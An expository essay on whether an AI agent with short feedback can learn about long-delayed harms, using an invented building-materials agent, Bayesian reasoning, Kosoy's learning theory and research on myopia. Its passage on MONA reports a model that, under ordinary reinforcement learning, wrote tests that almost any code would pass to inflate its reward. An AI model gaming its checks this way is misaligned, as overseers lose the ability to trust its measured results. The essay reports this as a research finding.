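# Learning about long-delayed consequences from recorded history and other agents' experience

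## What an agent with short feedback can and cannot observe

A building material, a drug or a planning decision can do most of its good or harm decades after someone chose it. An artificial agent that makes such choices learns from feedback, such as a score, a complaint or a measured result. Its feedback horizon is the time after an action during which the results can still reach the agent or change its training. A delayed effect is one that appears only after that time. The agent's designer has to give it some initial assumption about delayed effects. One candidate is the short-range prior, which gives more weight to worlds in which what happens depends only on the recent past. People disagree about whether anything could count as evidence for or against that prior. Much of the disagreement is about records, meaning the histories, scientific reports, registers and logs in which people have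 stored what they did and what came of it.

Take an invented agent that approves building materials for a city. For 30 days after each approval it receives the invoices and any complaints from the site. Then the file closes, and nothing more about that building ever reaches it. One product on its list, a cheap insulating board, contains a fibre. In a harmless world the fibre does nothing to anybody. In a harmful world it gives some of the people who breathe it a fatal lung disease about 30 years later. (Asbestos is the obvious real counterpart, but the numbers here are made up.)

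On day 30 these two worlds look identical. The board costs the same, takes the same time to install, and leads to the same few complaints about dust.

### Why the odds do not move

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for how far evidence should shift a comparison between two hypotheses. It multiplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence, by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. The explainer site Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* page uses a murder as an example. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs White with probability 5%, a knifed victim favours Plum by 5 to 1. A detective who initially thought White twice as likely as Plum should now favour Plum by 5 to 2.

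For the insulating board, with D standing for everything the agent receives in 30 days, the rule reads:

P(harmful | D) / P(harmless | D) = [P(D | harmful) / P(D | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

Both worlds give D the same probability, so the fraction in the middle is 1. An agent that started at 1 to 99 against harm is still at 1 to 99 after a trouble-free month. A thousand trouble-free months on a thousand sites don't change the odds either, because 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times is 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, evidence affects the comparison of two hypotheses only through this fraction.

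If the fibre caused an early symptom, the agent could learn something from thirty-day data, but not whether the fibre causes disease decades later. Suppose 4% of sites report coughing in the harmful world and 3% in the harmless one. If the harmful world is the real one, the likelihood ratio in its favour typically reaches about 5 after 1,000 approvals and several million after 10,000. Now add a third world, in which the fibre makes people cough for a month and has no other effect. Thirty-day data would look the same in this world as in the harmful one, so the likelihood ratio between those two stays at 1. The agent has learned that the fibre irritates throats, but the link between coughing in the first month and disease in the thirtieth year comes from the hypotheses it held before any data arrived.

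### Three claims under one name

"Short-range" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

The window claim is that the next observation depends only on the last k observations, or P(x_{t+1} | the whole past) = P(x_{t+1} | x_t, …, x_{t−k+1}). Statisticians call a process with this property a Markov chain of order k. For a building, the claim would mean that someone with the last month of site reports can forecast the next report as well as someone with the complete file.

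The fading claim is that the effect of an action shrinks with time, so that two worlds which differ only in one long-ago approval become harder and harder to tell apart. A learning algorithm can have this claim built into it. In the discussion under *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, one commenter proposes crediting every reward to all the actions before it, with a weight that decays as the actions recede. The reply is that this amounts to a fixed model in which actions matter more for rewards close to them in time. (A decaying weight can also express a preference, if the designer simply cares less about distant rewards. That is a different thing from believing that distant effects are small.)

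Statisticians have their own versions of the fading claim, called mixing assumptions. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, writes that nobody can verify them against a general alternative such as stationarity, which is roughly the assumption that the date on an observation carries no information. He adds that they are not easy to assess informally from data either. An observer whose record of the process kept growing would face the same difficulty, so a short feedback horizon is not the cause.

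The present-state claim is that the past acts on the future only through the present state of the world, so a complete description of today would make history redundant. Much of physics supports this claim, though physicists and philosophers debate it. Adlam (2018), in *Spooky Action at a Temporal Distance*, contends that the assumption of temporal locality arose for historical and pragmatic reasons rather than good scientific ones. Horvat (2026), in *Locality, Probability and the Relevance of History*, accepts the lesson of relativity that what happens at a place depends on what happened in its immediate causal past, the nearby region from which an influence no faster than light could have arrived. For theories that involve chance, he argues this means that the probability of an event depends on the probabilities of events in its immediate causal past. In the physicist John Bell's better-known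 criterion, those earlier events themselves fix the probability. Horvat argues that Bell's criterion follows from his own reading only if one also assumes that history is irrelevant, and he takes the experiments that violate Bell's inequalities to show that history is, in a sense, relevant. These arguments concern quantum correlations and give no reason to doubt the present-state claim for buildings and lungs, where it looks like a safe working assumption.

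A short observation window can be enough even when an action has a permanent effect. If a house is demolished and nobody touches the plot afterward, whether a house stands there tomorrow depends only on whether one stands there today. An agent can learn this from a one-day window, even though the effect of the demolition never fades.

### A long delay made of short steps

The fibre example separates the claims in a way that matters more for the agent. Suppose that in the harmful world a lung with fibres in it goes through ten stages of damage, and a doctor would notice only the last. Each month the lung has a 1 in 36 chance of moving to the next stage, so each stage lasts three years on average and all ten last thirty. Nobody can get through ten stages in the first month, so the 30-day data are identical with and without the disease.

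In this toy model the present-state claim holds exactly, because the state of a lung next month depends only on its state this month. But the site reports don't record the state of anyone's lungs. An inspector who, unlike the agent, could keep reading the reports indefinitely might compare two 29-year-old buildings, one with the board and one without. She would find no illness reported at either building this month, last month or the year before, yet a diagnosis next month is more likely in the building with the board. The window claim therefore fails for any window that does not reach back to the construction.

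The lung is a hidden state, a part of the world that carries the effects of the past forward but does not appear in the observations. A standard model for such cases is the hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends only on the one before it and produces a visible symbol. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) notes that the visible symbols need not form a Markov chain themselves.

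Even when the best forecast depends on a single bit of information about the past, no fixed window of recent symbols is sure to contain it. The Even Process, which appears in *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators* (2011), has two hidden states and produces strings of 0s and 1s in which every unbroken run of 1s has even length. Suppose a fair coin decides the next symbol whenever the current run of 1s is even or empty. An observer who has counted the 1s since the last 0 knows whether the next symbol must be a 1 or is a coin toss. An observer who sees only the last 20 symbols, all of them 1s, can't tell whether the count is odd or even, so the best forecast gives the next 1 a probability of two thirds. Widening the window to 200 symbols doesn't change the forecast if those are all 1s as well.

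The fading claim may well be true of the fibre over a long enough period, since everyone who breathed it will have died of some cause within two centuries. But for an agent whose feedback stops at day 30, the data would be a fair guide only if the effects faded within that month. The present-state claim, that causes act only on what comes next, does not imply that effects die out quickly. The present-state claim holds in the harmful world, where the fibre still kills people 30 years later.

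### The unobservability objection

With these pieces in place the objection is short.

1. The agent receives the results of an action only within the feedback horizon.
2. For a world without delayed effects there is a matching world with them that gives every result inside the horizon the same probability.
3. Evidence changes the odds between two worlds only through the likelihood ratio.
4. Between the two matching worlds that ratio is 1, however many actions the agent takes.
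5. So the agent's odds between them at the end are the odds it had at the start, and its own observations neither support nor undermine a short-range prior.

The agent's own feedback need not be its only evidence. A system that has learned from medical reports, histories and registers has second-hand evidence of the outcomes of actions that other people took decades ago.

Ten thousand approvals without a complaint are not evidence for or against the assumption that effects are short-lived, because a world where the harm appears after 30 days would have produced the same record. Some people think there are good reasons to keep a short-range prior, but any such reasons have to come from outside the 30-day data.

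An agent with short feedback faces a harder problem than ordinary credit assignment, which is the problem of turning feedback into a better strategy. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an agent that takes the critical action at time 12 and sees the payoff only at time 32. That agent must work out which of its many actions earned the payoff, but an agent with a feedback horizon of ten steps would never see the payoff at all. Demski's diagnosis still applies. As far as he can tell, matching rewards to actions requires either an assumption or a separately learned model of the world. The usual assumption is that experience divides into episodes with unrelated rewards, such as single games of chess. This is fine for most practical tasks. But for an agent at large in a complex world, according to the discussion under the essay, there is "no particular bound on how the past may relate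 to present reward", so an episode boundary is a hard-coded prior that actions affect rewards only over a short range.

### Myopic training and myopic thinking

An agent with short feedback does not necessarily reason short-sightedly. Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate results, whereas a system that thinks myopically does not consider later effects when it chooses. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this kind of thinking "myopic cognition" and holds that myopic training might produce it but is not sufficient for it.

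That essay uses a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and a penalty of 10 in the next. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode should press it, much as the building agent should approve the cheap board. If the penalty instead falls on every step after the thousandth, and the system does not know which step it is at, it may have a reason not to press. By the essay's calculation, it has one once it assigns more than a 10% chance to being past the thousandth step, because it might receive the penalty in the current episode. It then behaves as if it cared about the future, although it still cares only about the current episode.

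Language models are a familiar example of learning from very short feedback, because their basic training rewards them for predicting the next fragment of text. Yet they write working code and solve hard mathematical problems, which *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes as a sign that they can plan ahead to some extent.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses the gap between training and thinking. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, pushes it towards actions that maximise the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later ones. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will turn out to be. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned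 to write tests that almost any code would pass, so it earned a high measured reward even though its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

The approval score has to come from the overseer's foresight, because the multi-step cheating could return when the researchers let the score depend on actual outcomes. A MONA version of the building agent would therefore account for consequences decades ahead only as well as its overseer could predict them, and an overseer who marked down the insulating board would be relying on something other than the agent's 30 days of results. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the method removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but a model may still pursue longer plans that it acquired in some other way.

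It can be hard to tell from outside how far ahead a system is optimising. Many recommender systems choose each item separately, which looks myopic, but they may be maximising a long-term metric. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that, where developers keep retraining such a system, its effective horizon may be best thought of as the longest horizon in any of its metrics. If the city scored each approval by its forecast repair costs over ten years, the building agent would in that sense have a ten-year horizon, even though every file still closed on day 30.

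Demski's *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes not remembering the past from not looking ahead, and a system can have either limitation without the other. The building agent could keep every file it has closed and still ignore everything beyond the month, or it could forget each file immediately and still consider effects in 2056. If it contains a language model trained on text about dust diseases, it can forecast what the fibre will do to a lung over 30 years. The forecast may be good, but the agent will never get results from its own sites to correct it.

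## The view that a short-range prior must rest on something other than the agent's observations

Someone can fully accept the unobservability objection and still recommend a short-range prior. People have looked for reasons outside the agent's feedback, in learning theory, in physics, and in calculations of how much an agent gives up by ignoring distant times. No single author seems to have combined these into one argument, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Some bear on whether the prior is true. Others suggest only that it is useful to an agent that needs some starting assumption, or that an agent loses little on average if the prior is wrong.

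### Why a learner has to assume something

The argument for making any assumption at all comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning for AI safety. Much of her work concerns traps, which are actions whose long-term damage nobody can undo. An agent that learns about a trap by trying it learns too late. Kosoy first described her research programme in 2018, and she writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that it has since gained new results and directions but kept much the same spirit.

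Learning theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, which is how much less it can expect to achieve than if it had known from the start which world it was in. Regret is measured here as a share of the best achievable total. A collection of possible worlds is learnable if a single algorithm's regret shrinks towards zero in every one of them as the agent cares about a longer and longer future. A longer future usually helps because the mistakes an agent makes while learning take up a smaller share of it.

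Kosoy illustrates a collection that no algorithm can learn with a panel of two buttons. One button leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, and there is no way to find out which is which without pressing one. Anyone who waits longer than a minute goes to Hell. If Heaven scores 1 and Hell scores 0, an agent that presses button A with probability p, and B otherwise, has a regret of 1 − p when A leads to Heaven and p when B does. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least a half in at least one of the two worlds, however long the future is.

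The collection of all worlds a computer could simulate contains pairs like this one, so no algorithm can learn that collection either. Kosoy concludes that a definition of intelligence that explains why intelligence works so well must include some assumption about the environment.

Only one version of a short-range prior is a candidate for that assumption. The window claim, that the next observation depends only on the last few, excludes neither button world, because whether someone is in Hell tomorrow depends only on whether they are there today. The present-state claim excludes neither world for the same reason. The fading claim excludes both, because Hell doesn't wear off. If the effects of every action end within 30 days, a mistake can do harm for at most 30 days, which is 0.1% of a future of 30,000 days. An agent with a 30-day feedback horizon would also see everything the mistake did.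 So assuming that effects fade within the feedback horizon both limits the harm a mistake can do and lets the agent see all of it, and an agent that learns by trial and error needs both.

However, many other assumptions would also make the collection learnable. For example, an agent could assume that the left-hand button always leads to Heaven. Kosoy points out that a collection containing only one world is trivially learnable, since the best policy for that world has no regret in it. The theorem shows that the agent must assume something, but it gives no basis for choosing among the assumptions that would work.

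Some collections are learnable even though they contain traps. Kosoy describes a procedure in which the agent takes only actions it knows to be safe in every world it considers possible. The results may rule out some of those worlds, and the agent then adds to its list of safe actions any that are safe in all the remaining worlds, and continues. The building agent would start with brick, but thirty days of experience with brick can't show what the fibre does in thirty years unless the agent's hypotheses already link the two. Without such a link, the procedure would leave the insulating board off the list indefinitely, which may be right but is not what the agent would decide under a short-range prior.

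Many learning algorithms follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which raises a related difficulty. They assume the best about an untried action because a disappointing reward will soon correct the assumption if it is wrong. A short-range prior is similarly optimistic about harms that appear late, but the correction never reaches an agent whose file closes on day 30. Kosoy suggests a more careful rule, which is to be optimistic where uncertainty is easy to resolve and pessimistic where it is hard. Under this rule, the agent should be more wary of fibres than of invoices.

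A commenter who debated the programme with Kosoy objected to requiring learnability at all. The commenter would not rule out either button world, and argued that an agent can have a fixed prior, maximise its expected score, and accept that it will do badly in some worlds. On this view, the two buttons show that guarantees of eventual success suit bounded problems but not steering a civilisation.

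Kosoy answers that agents of this kind can suffer from what she calls Bayesian paranoia. Suppose an agent's prior gives some weight to the hypothesis that raising its left arm will send it to Hell. The hypothesis is simple, so its weight isn't negligible. The agent therefore never raises its arm and never learns that the hypothesis is false. Kosoy suspects that some optimism is part of rationality, and notes that optimism has a good track record. The first people to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

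The building agent has a similar problem. For any material, someone can describe a world in which it kills people after 30 years, and an agent that took every such world seriously would approve nothing. Even that would not be safe, because refusing a material can also have delayed effects. An agent that has to act needs some way to dismiss most of these worlds without testing them, and a short-range prior dismisses them all. That makes the prior useful, but it doesn't show that the prior is true. An assumption that dismissed only the far-fetched worlds would be more useful.

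### What physics offers

Kosoy tentatively suggested that humanity avoids traps largely because its environment is fairly favourable, with human history being very roughly a series of episodes that each last one lifetime. The commenter found this kind of assumption too magical, like assuming that things end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. The commenter thought it would be better to assume specific features of the world that make traps avoidable, and listed some.

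Several items on the list concern physical law. The laws of physics are the same at all places and times, and they are local, so an action first affects its surroundings. Its predictable effects are typically local too, and after a while most of them dissipate, for instance into heat. A stone thrown into the sea makes a splash, then a ripple, then warms the water very slightly, and soon nobody could detect any sign of the throw in the sea.

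The commenter counts the butterfly effect in favour of dissipation, although it is the obvious objection. The butterfly effect is the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat can lead to a tornado weeks later on another continent. If a wingbeat changes the weather unpredictably, a planner can treat its effects as heat, the way an engineer treats the motions of individual molecules.

Physicists and philosophers disagree about what the wingbeat does. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, conclude that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because the disturbance is so small that friction between molecules dominates it. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* treats the butterfly effect as a real but unusual case of counterfactual dependence, in which the tornado would not have happened without the wingbeat, but the wingbeat does not change the tornado's probability. A planner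 can leave this dispute open, because a disturbance that dies out leaves nothing to plan for, and nobody can use one that survives without changing any probabilities to choose between flapping and not flapping.

The same list contains two exceptions that matter a great deal for the building agent. The first is a system in which small changes have large and predictable effects, such as a computer, where altering one instruction can change everything the machine does. The commenter observes that someone has often put effort into building and maintaining such systems, so at least some people can understand how they work. The second covers effects that dissipate only partly and persist statistically. Long after an earthquake, nobody can trace what each falling brick led to, but the area has still lost a certain amount of production and health.

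Agents do most of their work in maintained systems, even though such systems may be rare in the universe. Cities repair their buildings, courts enforce old laws, and programmers keep old software running. People ask for advice on building materials partly because they want what they build to last. So a survey of all physical disturbances, most of which fade quickly, would overstate how quickly the effects of an agent's decisions disappear.

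The insulating board falls partly under each exception. People maintain the wall that contains it, and the disease it causes is statistical, since nobody can say which resident will fall ill but a larger share of them do in the harmful world. A fibre in a lung fits neither exception. It is a small, durable object that nobody maintains, and it stays in place because nothing removes it.

The fact that effects eventually dissipate also doesn't determine how quickly a particular action's effects will fade. An effect that halves every week loses about 95% of its strength in 30 days, while one that halves every ten years loses less than 1% over the same period. Both eventually dissipate, and physicists expect that on the longest timescales everything will run down to a uniform state in which no past action makes a visible difference.

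Kosoy thought the list reasonable overall. She took the points about locality and dissipation to mean that the environment is effectively reversible for the human species as a whole, so long as nobody pushes on it too hard. Large-scale physics isn't strictly reversible, but with a steady source of usable energy such as the sun, people can repair much of what they break. The condition about pushing too hard is important for an artificial agent, because a policy may be reversible when one builder follows it on one site but irreversible when a system that approves materials for a whole city follows it.

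She also raised the possibility that harm might follow an analytic function, a curve so smooth that anyone who knows it exactly on a short interval can work out its values everywhere. An analytic function that is zero for the first 30 days is zero for ever, so a month with exactly no harm would establish that there was never going to be any. Arbitrary computer programs lack this property, because a program can do nothing until day 10,000 and then do something else.

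Smoothness helps only an agent with impossibly precise data. Suppose each of the ten stages of lung damage in the harmful world ends at a random moment, after three years on average, instead of at the end of a month. The chance of having passed through all ten by time t is then a smooth curve that is above zero from the start. At t = 1 month it is roughly (1/36)^10 / 10!, or less than 1 in 10^22. Although the curve reflects the coming disease from the first day, no number of approvals would let the agent distinguish it from a flat line.

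Dissipation is the strongest argument that a short-range prior is true, at least in its fading version and for most physical disturbances. It is based on evidence, since people learned about friction and heat by experiment. But it supports only the claim that most effects fade. An agent's designer needs to know how much of the total good and harm comes from the effects that don't fade, and a few of these can account for most of it.

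### How little a short memory costs a forecaster

Another way to defend the prior is to grant that it may be false and work out how much harm that would do. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise answer for forecasting by comparing two forecasters of a sequence. One knows the process that generates the sequence and remembers the entire past. The other sees only the last L observations, but knows how often each possible next observation follows each short run of observations.

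The comparison uses two quantities, both in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The error is the extra surprise that the forgetful forecaster suffers per step, on average, because its probabilities are worse. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler or KL error.) The other quantity is I, the mutual information between past and future, which measures how much a complete knowledge of the past would reduce someone's uncertainty about everything still to come. The theorem is that

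average error ≤ I / L

This formula does not depend on the delay between a cause and its effect. If the process is a hidden Markov model with n hidden states, I is at most log n. With 1,024 hidden states that is 10 bits, so a forecaster that uses only the last 1,000 observations loses at most 0.01 bits a step, even if the starting point affects the process forever.

The proof works because a surprising observation is informative. It divides time into blocks of L steps. At any moment in a block, the forgetful forecaster's window reaches back at least to the start of that block. So it can do worse than its rival only if the next observation depends on something from before the block that the observations since then have not already revealed. When that observation arrives, it provides part of the missing information, which stays in the window for the rest of the block. The past contains only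 I bits of information about the future, so the losses within a block add up to at most I on average, or I / L per step.

Any fixed window can fail on the Even Process, but this result shows that the loss is small. The process has only two hidden states, so I is at most 1 bit, and a forecaster that sees the last 20 symbols loses at most 0.05 bits a step. The forecaster does badly only during long unbroken runs of 1s, which are rare.

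An invented process with a long delay shows most clearly what the average hides. The process runs in cycles of 2,000 steps, and the forecaster always knows its position in the cycle. Each cycle starts with the result of a fair coin toss, which appears again 1,000 steps later. Every other observation is blank. A forecaster that remembers only the last 100 steps predicts the blanks perfectly. When the repeat is due, it has forgotten the toss, so it gives heads a probability of one half and loses 1 bit.

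The forecaster loses 1 bit every 2,000 steps, or 0.0005 bits a step. The past holds 1 bit about the future for half of each cycle and none for the other half, so I, the average over time, is 0.5. With L = 100, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.005, ten times the actual loss. With L = 999, it allows 0.0005005, and the forecaster still loses 0.0005. The toss is just outside its window, and one more step of memory would remove the error.

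The forecaster with the short memory has a very low average error, but it can do no better than guess at the one step in each cycle where there is anything to predict. Its rival is always right at that step. If the coin determined whether a material was lethal, with its first appearance as the approval and its second as the diagnosis, an agent could have an average error of 0.0005 bits and still know nothing about which materials are lethal.

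Sharan and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. They say their theorem can be read as "a kind of negative result" for settings such as natural language, where long-range dependencies seem crucial. It shows that average error is a poor measure for training and judging models in those settings, since a model that takes no account of how long the dependencies are can score well on it. They suggest judging a forecaster only at chosen steps, or giving it more credit for correctly predicting rare observations, although they suspect that similar theorems might hold for some of those measures. They consider average error a meaningful measure, and the theorem very good news, for financial forecasting and low-level language tasks such as those in text recognition.

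Longer windows also require more data. A sequence of 0s and 1s has about a million possible windows of length 20 and about a trillion of length 40, and a simple forecaster must learn what tends to follow each one. The paper gives reasons to think that no efficient method could work with far less data in general, assuming a certain class of computational problems is as hard as it appears.

The theorem also lets the forgetful forecaster see the coin's second appearance in every cycle, an advantage the building agent lacks. The forecaster has forgotten the cause by then, but it observes the effect and knows how often heads and tails come up at that step. An agent with a short feedback horizon would never see the second appearance, so it could not even learn that the odds were even. Remembering only the last month is a lesser handicap than never hearing about anything that happens after a month,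 and the theorem is about the lesser one. It shows that assuming the window claim does little harm even where the claim is false, provided that every step matters equally.

### Shorter plans when data are few

Jiang and co-authors showed in 2015 that an agent planning with a model learned from little data can do better if it plans over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of deliberate restriction regularisation. It stops a learner from treating noise in a small sample as a pattern.

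For example, suppose an agent is choosing between two boards, one of which is 1 unit of money cheaper today. Their later costs may also differ, and the agent has to estimate that difference from past cases, each of which has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A short-sighted agent ignores later costs and always buys the cheaper board, while a far-sighted agent buys it unless it estimates that the board will cost over 1 unit more later.

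Suppose first that the later costs are the same, so the cheap board is the right choice. With only 4 past cases, the far-sighted agent's estimate has a standard deviation of 5, and the agent wrongly rejects the cheap board 42% of the time. Now suppose the cheap board costs 3 units more later on. The short-sighted agent always chooses it and loses 2 units, while the far-sighted agent makes that mistake 34% of the time.

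| | Average loss if later costs are equal | Average loss if the cheap board costs 3 more later |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agent | 0 | 2 |
| Far-sighted agent, 4 past cases | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Far-sighted agent, 400 past cases | 0.02 | almost 0 |

With 4 past cases, the short-sighted agent does better overall if fewer than about 24% of cheap boards have the extra later cost, and with 400 cases that threshold falls to about 1%. So the advantage of a short horizon shrinks as data accumulate. Later research found more generally that the best planning horizon grows as the agent gets more data or a better prior.

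A better prior helps because the far-sighted agent in the example naively takes an estimate from 4 noisy cases at face value. If it knew that only 5% of cheap boards have a hidden cost, it could weigh the 4 cases against that background and would rarely reject a good board. An agent that did this correctly would discount an estimate according to how doubtful it was, whatever date it concerned. It would not need to shorten its horizon, which is a crude substitute for knowing how far to trust its forecasts.

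A planner can also shorten its horizon while believing in delayed effects. It can be certain that delayed harms exist and still leave them out of its calculations because it can't estimate them well enough for including them to help. The result supports a shorter horizon as a way of calculating with a poor model, and this would hold even in a world full of slow poisons, as long as the data were bad enough and most of the choices harmless enough.

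The building agent has less information than the planners in this kind of analysis. In the standard setting, an agent sees the complete state of the world after each step, so it can learn what one step does and chain many steps together to predict the distant future. With enough short observations, it can learn about long delays. The agent in the city can't do this because it never sees the state of anybody's lungs, and it has no past cases of the later harms to learn from either.

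An agent with no cases to learn from must choose between the boards on its prior alone. The cheap board saves 1 unit for certain and has a chance q of costing 3 later, so it is worth buying if q is below a third. An agent that adopts a short horizon behaves as if it had assumed that q is low. The argument for short horizons therefore shows that they are useful to an agent with little data if serious delayed effects are uncommon, which is close to the short-range prior itself.

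### Long plans in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a broader argument of the same type. They contend that no agent, however clever, gains much from long-term strategy when the world is unpredictable. If they are right, a system that plans only for the near future loses very little.

This view could be right because forecast errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Suppose that the errors double every two days, and that the first measurements are a thousand times more accurate than the forecast needs to be. After ten doublings, or 20 days, the forecast is worthless. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend its range by 20 days, and instruments a million times more accurate would extend it by 40, so each additional 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. In chess, by contrast, the rules are fixed and both players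 can see the whole board, so a player keeps benefiting from calculating further ahead.

The argument is persuasive about competition between agents. If neither a brilliant strategist nor a competent one can predict more than a few months ahead, the brilliant one can't win by planning for decades. But how much an agent gains from skill at long-range planning is a separate question from how much its actions affect the distant future. If nobody could foresee delayed effects, those effects could still be enormous, and a thoughtful planner would do as badly as a careless one.

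Outcomes can also be predictable on average when they are unpredictable in detail. An insurer can't say which of its customers will die in a given year but can forecast fairly accurately how many will. Likewise, nobody could predict one resident's jobs and addresses over the next thirty years, but "more people in these buildings will develop lung disease" could be a reliable forecast over the same period. Making that forecast requires knowledge of the fibre, and skill at strategy adds little.

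When the future really is unpredictable, an agent that ignores it misses a reason to keep its options open. Suppose the city can choose between a board that workers can later remove in a day and one that they must seal permanently into the walls. If nobody knows what people will learn about either board over the next 30 years, that is a reason to pay something extra for the removable one. An agent with a short-range prior wouldn't pay it, because nobody asks to have a board taken out within its 30 days. So Barak and Edelman's argument supports the conclusion that an agent loses little by giving up elaborate long-range plans. It doesn't support giving up all concern for the long run, because the city can have reason to choose the removable board just by expecting to be surprised.

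## The view that recorded experience supplies the missing observations

The building agent never learns what happened in year 30, but builders, residents and doctors have already lived through delays of that length, and some of them recorded what went into the walls and who later fell ill. An agent that can read those records has evidence that its own files will never contain. This reply can accept the unobservability objection, which is only about the agent's own feedback. The reply has four steps.

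1. Somebody else took an action and waited out the delay.
2. A record holds both the action and its eventual outcome.
3. A learner can read about both in the same afternoon.
4. So the learner's feedback horizon doesn't limit the length of the delays it can find out about.

Suppose the city has an old register of 2,000 people who lived with the insulating board 40 years ago, and 12 of them later developed the lung disease. In the harmless world, 1 person in 1,000 gets this disease anyway, so the register should contain about 2 cases. In the harmful world the rate is 1 in 200, which would mean about 10. Twelve cases favour the harmful world by roughly 80,000 to 1. An agent that started at 1 to 99 against harm should now favour it by more than 800 to 1, although a thousand trouble-free months had left its odds where they were. (The calculation takes the register at face value, and it assumes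 that today's board is the same product as the old one.)

Language models learn from records like this by default. If an obituary describes a man who cut these boards in 1962 and died of lung disease in 1994, a model in training is scored immediately on its prediction of the cause of death, although the exposure and the death are 32 years apart. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post that GPT-4 largely wrote from its author's ideas, explains why such scores can still reward thinking about the future. To predict a strong chess player's next move well, for example, a model has to work out how the opponent might respond. The post also notes that human-written training text exists before the model does anything, so the model's actions can't influence it. Training on this text is therefore passive learning, in which the learner can't add to the data by acting.

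The exposure and the death may be pages apart in the text, so it also matters whether training connects distant passages. The post describes an informal experiment with four ordinary models and four altered ones, in which training could not adjust earlier computations to help with later predictions. The alteration harmed performance only a little in the smallest models, but more as size increased. The post gives no figures, so this is weak evidence that ordinary training connects distant passages.

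### Four channels

Dated narratives, such as memoirs, court testimony and histories, preserve the order of events and often people's reasons. A fitter might recall that he cut the board without a mask because his foreman thought the dust was harmless, and that 32 years later he could no longer climb stairs. The learner gets one example of a long-delayed consequence and a plausible explanation for it. It doesn't find out how many fitters cut the same board and stayed well, because people who stay healthy seldom write about their exposure to dust.

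A scientific report can state the delay between an action and its consequence. Because researchers have already collected and compared the cases, the learner can get from one sentence what it would otherwise need thousands of life histories to work out. But the learner has to trust the researchers' conclusion, since the report usually leaves out the individual cases needed to check it.

Records of outcomes, such as disease registers and maintenance logs, include the uneventful cases that memoirs leave out. However, the planning office may know which buildings contain the board while the hospital knows who is ill, and the second step of the reply fails unless somebody can match the two. Logs also rarely record why anything happened.

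The fourth channel is a human overseer who already knows the history. An inspector who remembers the last fibrous board can mark down the new one, and this mark reaches the agent within its 30 days. Even an agent that cannot read could learn from it. But the mark carries no information about the delay. The agent learns only that inspectors dislike fibres, and it would learn the same thing if the fibres made inspectors cough immediately.

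### Each life as an episode

Kosoy compares this inheritance of knowledge to a child's upbringing. Children explore a great deal and trust a parent to stop them from falling into traps. The parents learned from their own parents, and evolution put some knowledge into human DNA, but she recognises that this doesn't explain how the knowledge was first acquired.

Kosoy's tentative answer is that human history resembles a series of episodes, each one lifetime long, in which the learner improves from one to the next. If someone dies from eating the wrong mushroom, everyone else can learn from it. This works only if no single episode can ruin all the later ones. She thinks that a single person or small group would struggle to lead all of humanity into a trap, and that large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. An artificial agent that approved materials for every city would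 remove the second protection.

The commenter who debated the programme with Kosoy objected that if lives were episodes of this kind, people would be born with their ancestors' knowledge and would have no use for history. They saw history as a way of summarising data, building models and communicating across time. Kosoy answered that this took the comparison too literally. She said that people aren't born with the knowledge, but acquire it by methods that make it much easier to learn than to rediscover.

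She then proposed a condition under which such learning would be safe. It involves a series of learners, each more powerful than the last, such as evolution, humanity, a small group of people and perhaps an artificial agent. The first learner rarely falls into traps. After it has run for long enough, the second can study what it found and also rarely fall into traps, and the same applies to each later learner. Each new "layer of reality" is then safe to explore for a learner that has studied the earlier ones.

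When effects are delayed, a record may need to cover decades before it shows most of them. Take the lung disease with ten stages that each last three years on average. If nobody died of anything else, a record would contain only about 1 in 400 of the people who will eventually fall ill after 10 years, 14% after 20 years and 86% after 40. An agent that took over from the city's builders 10 years after the board came on the market would find almost no cases in the record, and it could wrongly conclude that the builders had already explored this layer.

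### Outcomes to copy or mechanisms to reason from

The commenter doubted that people avoid disasters by trial and error at all. In the commenter's view, people handled both CFCs, which are ozone-depleting gases, and nuclear deterrence by thinking. Exploring the present layer fully would mean starting nuclear wars to test theories about deterrence and nuclear winter.

Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite: people already know enough from earlier layers to see that nuclear war is a bad idea, and a learning algorithm can also reject an action without trying it. Her example was posterior sampling, which assigns a probability to each possible world, draws one world at random according to those probabilities, and follows the best policy for that world for a while. If an action is bad in every world with a nonzero probability, the algorithm never takes it.

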